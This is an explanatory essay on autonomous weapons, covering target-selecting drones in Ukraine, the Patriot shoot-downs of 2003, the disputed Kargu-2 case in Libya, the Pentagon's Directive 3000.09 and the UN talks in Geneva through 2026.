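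### Software that picks the target

A drone that finds its own target needs a classifier, software trained on many labelled images to sort new ones into categories such as "truck". The crew chooses an area and a category, and the software selects the specific object. Evidence about automated targeting is more limited, and its source matters more.

Some claims of autonomous attacks come only from manufacturers. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* recounts a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a bigger claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described a 2024 trial of drones that would attack anything they found in a given area. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use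 of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, adds that the trial used ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, and that operators who later sent other drones to check found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. It calls these statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Drones without a link send back no video, so this claim is not supported even by the kind of selective clip that Atherton warned about in 2022.

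According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot. Axe reports that the 1st Azov Corps sends Swift Beat's Hornet drones to hunt Russian supply trucks autonomously, as far as 100 miles from the front. Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets, and a person may still confirm each truck, but neither account shows how often this happens.

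In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Operators had sent the drone to the station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks was supposed to choose the exact target. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

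The details come from Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas for the New York Times's account. They found cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, according to Meduza's summary of the *NYT* report (2026). The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could view the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code for the kinds of target it would attack.

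These specialists are on the Ukrainian side, and outsiders have checked only part of their account. The newspaper's reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The missing antenna rules out a pilot at the end of the flight, but it doesn't prove that software chose the target, since a basic Shahed has no operator link either. The evidence for that is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

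It is also uncertain how common these drones are. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said Russia was using them en masse in Zaporizhzhia (Kostenko, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*), but the officials behind the later account described tests that had been going on since May. According to Meduza, machine vision had until then been used on a large scale only for the final approach, and Ukraine was testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea. In autumn 2026, President Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

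### Where the errors come in

Atherton's Brookings essay on loitering munitions offers a useful way to sort such failures. An autonomous weapon collects data through a sensor, interprets the data and then acts, and it can fail at any step. Unusual weather can interfere with the camera. The algorithm can mislabel a tree as a person "or worse, the reverse". The flight-control program can misjudge a distance. According to the published account, the Zaporizhzhia drone failed at the last step, when it did not get round the building. But if it had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station, as the people who sent it had planned.

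Atherton's "or worse" depends on what the drone does after it labels something. A drone that targets soldiers won't attack a person it mistakes for a tree. The dangerous mistake is to label a farmer as a soldier, which is the error Atherton's comparison with landmines highlights.

Atherton used two older demonstrations to show how easily machine vision can mislabel things. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a little tape on a 35-mph speed sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to speed up to 85. OpenAI got one of its own vision systems to identify a piece of fruit as an iPod by attaching a handwritten note reading "iPod". Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so these demonstrations don't show what would fool a current system, although a cheap drone computer can't run the largest models.

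Armies can also change what drones encounter. By October 2026, LB.ua was asking Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of drone AI, about dummy targets. CSIS reports that Russian troops switched to donkeys and horses for moving supplies as AI-enabled drones got better at finding vehicles. A classifier trained only on trucks will ignore a donkey, and retraining it to target donkeys would endanger farmers. In a second essay for Brookings, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, apparently from 2022, Atherton quotes Arthur Holland Michel on the general point that a battlefield will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and test a system.

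### The Patriot and the Tornado

Most of that second essay is about an accident with much older software. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, the Royal Air Force's first losses of the war. The battery's radar detects and identifies targets, and its computer calculates where a missile can intercept them. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which, like the HARM, homes in on radar, and which appeared to be attacking the battery. The soldiers followed the computer's recommendation and fired in self-defence.

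Other safeguards failed too. The battery never received the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal, because of a fault in either the aircraft's transponder or the battery's ability to receive the signal. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and had limited information about the airspace. British investigators also cited how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. Atherton judged that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shoot-down, though a working safeguard might still have prevented it.

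The US Army had also expected heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for a person to deliberate, so it let the Patriot batteries operate with a good deal of autonomy. But the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later counted only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter in the first 30 days of the war, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties.

At that ratio, even a very accurate system gives mostly false alarms. Suppose, as an illustration and not a measurement of the Patriot, that a system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly flights and catches every real missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise 41 false alarms and detect nine real attacks. An operator who approved all 50 launches would be wrong 82 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a drone that targets trucks. Nearly everything that moves at the front is military,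 but there is far more civilian traffic 100 miles behind it, so the same error rate will produce more wrong targets.

A person assigned to check each alarm may still miss the system's errors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's studies of the Patriot incidents, wrote in 2017 that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising automation. The army expects operators to catch the mistakes of a machine it installed because the machine supposedly does the job better than they do. In another Patriot incident in the same war, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 died after the system mistook the plane for a ballistic missile. The operator had approved the launch "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses.

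The Army now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. Crews typically still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so if it made the same mistake today, the crew could still be in automatic mode.

In UNITED24 Media, Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh raised a related objection to drone warfare, calling the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. They also have little time to resist that pressure. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drone units using AI to help identify targets, with human oversight, sometimes destroy a target just over 30 seconds after detecting it. The objection is weaker for simple terminal guidance, where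 the pilot picks a target without suggestions from the software. Hawley's finding is about people who watch a machine decide, so it applies most directly to software that proposes or selects targets.

### Letting the machine take the risk

In the Brookings essay, Atherton favors a remedy from Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the machine bears the risk. If an army accepts that it may lose an autonomous system, the system can wait or move closer for a better look before anyone fires. This does not suit the Patriot very well, since crew members who wait to see whether an incoming missile is real may be risking their own lives.

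The crew of a cheap one-way drone has little time or incentive to wait for a clearer view of the target, even though nobody is on board and the drone doesn't need to defend itself. Moving closer gives a clearer picture, but jamming is also strongest near the target, so the pilot may have lost the video by then, leaving only the software to receive that picture. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A drone that can't return is lost whether or not it attacks, so a crew that holds back still loses the drone and also misses the target.

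A narrower rule still holds, that a drone should abort its attack and crash somewhere empty when the target is in doubt. Losing a $700 FPV drone is a trivial price for not killing a stranger. Software can follow this rule without a link to an operator, provided that it can detect when the target is in doubt and that its makers and commanders accept fewer hits.

The case for guidance software is that drones without it are also dangerous. A jammed drone still carries a live explosive and comes down somewhere its pilot did not choose. If software raised the hit rate from one in ten to one in two, the number of drones that exploded or fell elsewhere for each successful attack would drop from nine to one. These rates are illustrative, as no independent count exists. *Ukranian Drones* points out that weapons under full human control have done immense harm to civilians, and that even GPS-guided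 missiles and laser-guided bombs have often struck the wrong places. A drone that hits what its pilot marked could well do less damage to everyone else.

This benefit depends on the pilot having marked a legitimate target. Terminal guidance would help pilots who hunt civilians just as much, and it lets an attack continue after the link is lost, when a Switchblade operator can no longer call it off. The argument is strongest for interceptors, small drones that crash into other drones. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, puts their success rate with AI assistance as high as 95 per cent, which is a best case. But their targets have nobody on board, and bringing down a Shahed over open country stops it from reaching a block of flats.

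## How the war changed the debate on autonomous weapons

In 2014, nearly eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, governments began UN talks on weapons that choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch and other groups had founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots in 2012. When Atherton took up the debate in the Brookings essay of August 2021, the best-known evidence that such a weapon had attacked people came from Libya, and experts disputed it.

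### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, drones attacked a retreating convoy of Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army near Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that the weapons used by Haftar's opponents included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that destroys itself when it attacks. According to the panel's text in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link, which the panel called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

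Atherton wrote that it was hard to say definitively whether a robot had made the decision to kill. That caution is justified, because the panel attributed the attack to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the former could have been ordinary piloted drones. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the panel had not made clear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously or manually (NPR, 2021). Ulrike Franke questioned whether it had caused any casualties. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

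The campaigners treated the matter as settled. Atherton quoted Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, which said that technology for targeting people without meaningful human control "is here now and is being used without regulation". The campaign wants the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand and be able to govern each use of force. Atherton also wrote that the report "confirmed the worst fears" of campaigners, which is too strong for such thin evidence unless it only describes how they took the news.

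### Landmines and two remedies

Atherton compared autonomous weapons with landmines, which a treaty bans partly because a farmer can set them off as easily as a soldier can. The comparison gave campaigners a more precise argument than Libya did, but it is less helpful for drafting a new treaty. Anyone who digs up a mine can see what sets it off, but a drone that attacks only radars may look identical to one that attacks people, and its owner can change the software overnight.

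One of two remedies the essay discusses from a report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was a full or partial moratorium, or limits on use. Atherton thought this would be difficult because so many countries already had loitering munitions. The essay lists seven producers and at least four buyers, and adds that armed groups had improvised their own from commercial drones. Atherton thought restricting the weapons to their original job of attacking air defences might be a way forward. This limit makes sense because air-defence radars emit a signal that distinguishes them from, for example, a farmer. But it would also rule out attacks on vehicles and soldiers, which are most of what armies in Ukraine want autonomy for.

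The other remedy was to have a soldier approve each target during the drone's flight, which Atherton doubted would work because jamming can cut the link. Ukrainian forces have nevertheless found a practical reason to keep a person involved. An interviewee told GZERO Media that recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the software's users concluded from the mistake that a human should still give the final confirmation. The risk to its own troops gives even an army indifferent to enemy civilians a reason to require this.

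### What the operator can know and control

Atherton's Switchblade explainer in Popular Science quoted Arthur Holland Michel's advice to focus on what operators know and can control rather than on definitions. The idea was older than the invasion. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, written within months of the panel's report, argued that nobody should waste time debating whether the Kargu-2 was a killer robot. It would meet most definitions if it could distinguish many kinds of target by itself, but it was closer to a heat-seeking missile if it only locked on to objects in its video. In either case, its operators had programmed the mission, which is a form of human control.

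This shift began before the war, but the war supplied better examples. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect its ships, is an autonomous weapon. When too many missiles approach for a person to track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, in which it selects and engages targets itself. But the operator is on the ship, knows what is attacking it and decides when automatic mode is necessary. The basic Shahed is not autonomous, yet its crew can do nothing if a building fills with people after launch. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would regulate the Phalanx but not the Shahed.

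The Phalanx example comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), which also explains why the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote US policy on these weapons in 2023, argues that the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. He prefers the term "human judgement", which a commander exercises by authorising force and an operator by launching the weapon. On this view, a missile that uses computer vision to find an enemy aircraft after launch still acts on a human decision, even if no one can overrule it.

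Nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight, as Horowitz says, but the gunner has chosen where it will land. The operator of a target-selecting drone has left part of that choice open, and has to know what else the drone might find to make an equally informed decision. That is feasible in a patch of sky containing only military aircraft, but much harder on a road 100 miles behind the front. Horowitz accepts a version of this point, writing that autonomous weapons are easier to imagine in "cleaner" environments and that an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight.

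Lawyers and officials need a definition of autonomous weapons because it determines which weapons a rule covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the Pentagon needs to update its definition of an autonomous weapon system. The military's working definition still centres on the drone or munition, even though the software that coordinates many drones may pick the target. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, combines drone video, satellite images and reports from civilians into a shared picture of the battlefield. If such software assigned a target and a pilot only flew the drone to it, an official who examined only the drone would find a human at the controls and no autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs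 in a munition or commands one.

Their paper also shows, unintentionally, how badly the field needs agreed terms. It states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Even the broader definition excludes systems in which a person clicks "approve" on every target the software proposes, however little that person knows. Holland Michel's test would cover such systems. The two approaches work best together, with a definition used to select weapons for review and his test used to guide the reviewers.

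### The Pentagon's directive

Ash Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. Horowitz calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The directive requires all semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to be tested to show they work as intended. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. Non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from this approval.

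The directive prohibits no type of weapon and places no limits on research or prototypes. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, which leaves room to argue about what is appropriate, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Opinions differ on how demanding the reviews are. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the senior review as incredibly rigorous, while Horowitz describes a simple checklist based on existing rules.

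The Pentagon issued a revised version of its directive on autonomy in weapons systems on 25 January 2023, eleven months into the full-scale war. The timing was largely due to a requirement that the department cancel, extend or revise its directives every ten years. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, gave the official reasons as changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, the last of which could include Ukraine. Horowitz later made the connection explicit, writing that the war had demonstrated the usefulness of AI-enabled weapons and the need for them when electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones.

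The update also changed little. Horowitz told reporters at the time that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare explained that some leaders in the department had seen the old version as a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons, and that the update was mainly meant to clarify the policy.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons. In a joint analysis with the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, it also warned that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. Horowitz would probably not deny this. He wants officials to stop treating the policy as an obstacle, and argues that it requires little more than the rules for any other weapon. He and his critics largely agree that the directive forbids little, but they disagree about whether it should forbid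 more.

On 5 June 2026 a White House memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. Bondar and Mande report that the memorandum's stated purpose was to keep pace with AI. They use Ukraine to argue for what the update should contain, but that does not show that the war prompted the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise connects the dispute over definitions to the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

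Spending has changed faster than the policy. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million. The 2027 budget request for the group was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Atherton does not appear to have written about any version of the directive.

### Geneva, 2021 to 2026

The UN talks had reached an impasse before the invasion. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In December 2021, the US representative called the latest outcome "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out, according to Fortune (2021). Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called the meeting "a car crash".

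In October 2022 the United States joined 69 other countries in acknowledging that autonomy in weapons raises serious concerns, as Human Rights Watch's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports. The concerns were general, including humanitarian, legal and security risks, so the statement is weak evidence that the war in Ukraine had changed any government's mind.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching them at the CCW's review conference that November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. After talks that ran through the night, the members agreed on 21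 November to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Coyle, by then at Human Rights Watch, called the result "disappointing".

Russia did the most to weaken the text, though its position is close to the American one. Both governments hold that existing international law is enough, according to TRENDS Research. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both also want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

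Ukraine's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, mentions Ukraine alongside the European and NATO states. Ukraine was not among the seven sponsors. Its defence ministry requires people to verify targets, but Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, told the Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy." A treaty without Russia would restrict Ukraine but not its enemy, which gives Kyiv a reason for caution whatever it thinks of the principle.

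The war has most clearly influenced the arguments of those who want a treaty. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that they cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News presents the weak result of the talks as a sign of how hard diplomacy is amid global conflicts and rivalry between military powers. But the war did not create the opposition to a treaty. The Harvard clinic and Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that the United States, Russia, Israel and other countries developing these weapons had resisted one since the talks began.

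### An argument for rules, or against a ban

Campaigners see the war as a reason to act quickly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* calls drone combat in Ukraine a "cautionary tale", in which soldiers wear civilian clothes to evade drones while targeting systems struggle to tell combatants from everyone else. These problems make each other worse, because a classifier loosened to catch disguised soldiers will also select more civilians. Activists in Geneva said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in only a few conflicts and were not yet widespread, which would leave some time to act. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, had made a similar appeal in Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, calling this the "Oppenheimer moment" of a generation.

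Others conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons has become unrealistic. In February 2023, the headline of *Killer robots are the future of warfare* (Dawes, 2023) called them the "inevitable next step" in the invasion. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues made the general argument in slides for a machine-learning conference. They wish nobody had developed killer robots, but think they are already too numerous and too useful for governments to accept a ban. Banned weapons, they argue, tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. Their slides are not about Ukraine, but jamming there has strengthened the argument that autonomous weapons are useful.

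Most countries gave up landmines even though armies had already laid them in huge numbers. Supporters of that ban negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in talks that no single government could veto. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be negotiated the same way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons might not bind the countries that build most of them.

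The two readings of the war conflict more over a total ban than over narrower rules. Thoni said the next two years should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate, and Germany and the Netherlands already favour dividing weapons in a similar way. Atherton's 2021 idea of restricting loitering munitions to air defences is a similar approach. Horowitz opposes new restrictions, but he too thinks it is far easier to show that software can identify ships and aircraft than that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. Armies would therefore lose less from a ban on software that selects people than from a ban on all autonomous targeting. Atherton does not appear to have published a view on any of these options between 2024 and 2026.

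Even a narrow rule would need a way to detect violations. UNIDIR warned in its commentary on Libya that an autonomous drone looks just like any other, and that inspecting its insides won't always reveal what it can do. The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a partial exception. Ukrainian specialists could read the target categories in its code, but only because its makers had left the computer unencrypted.
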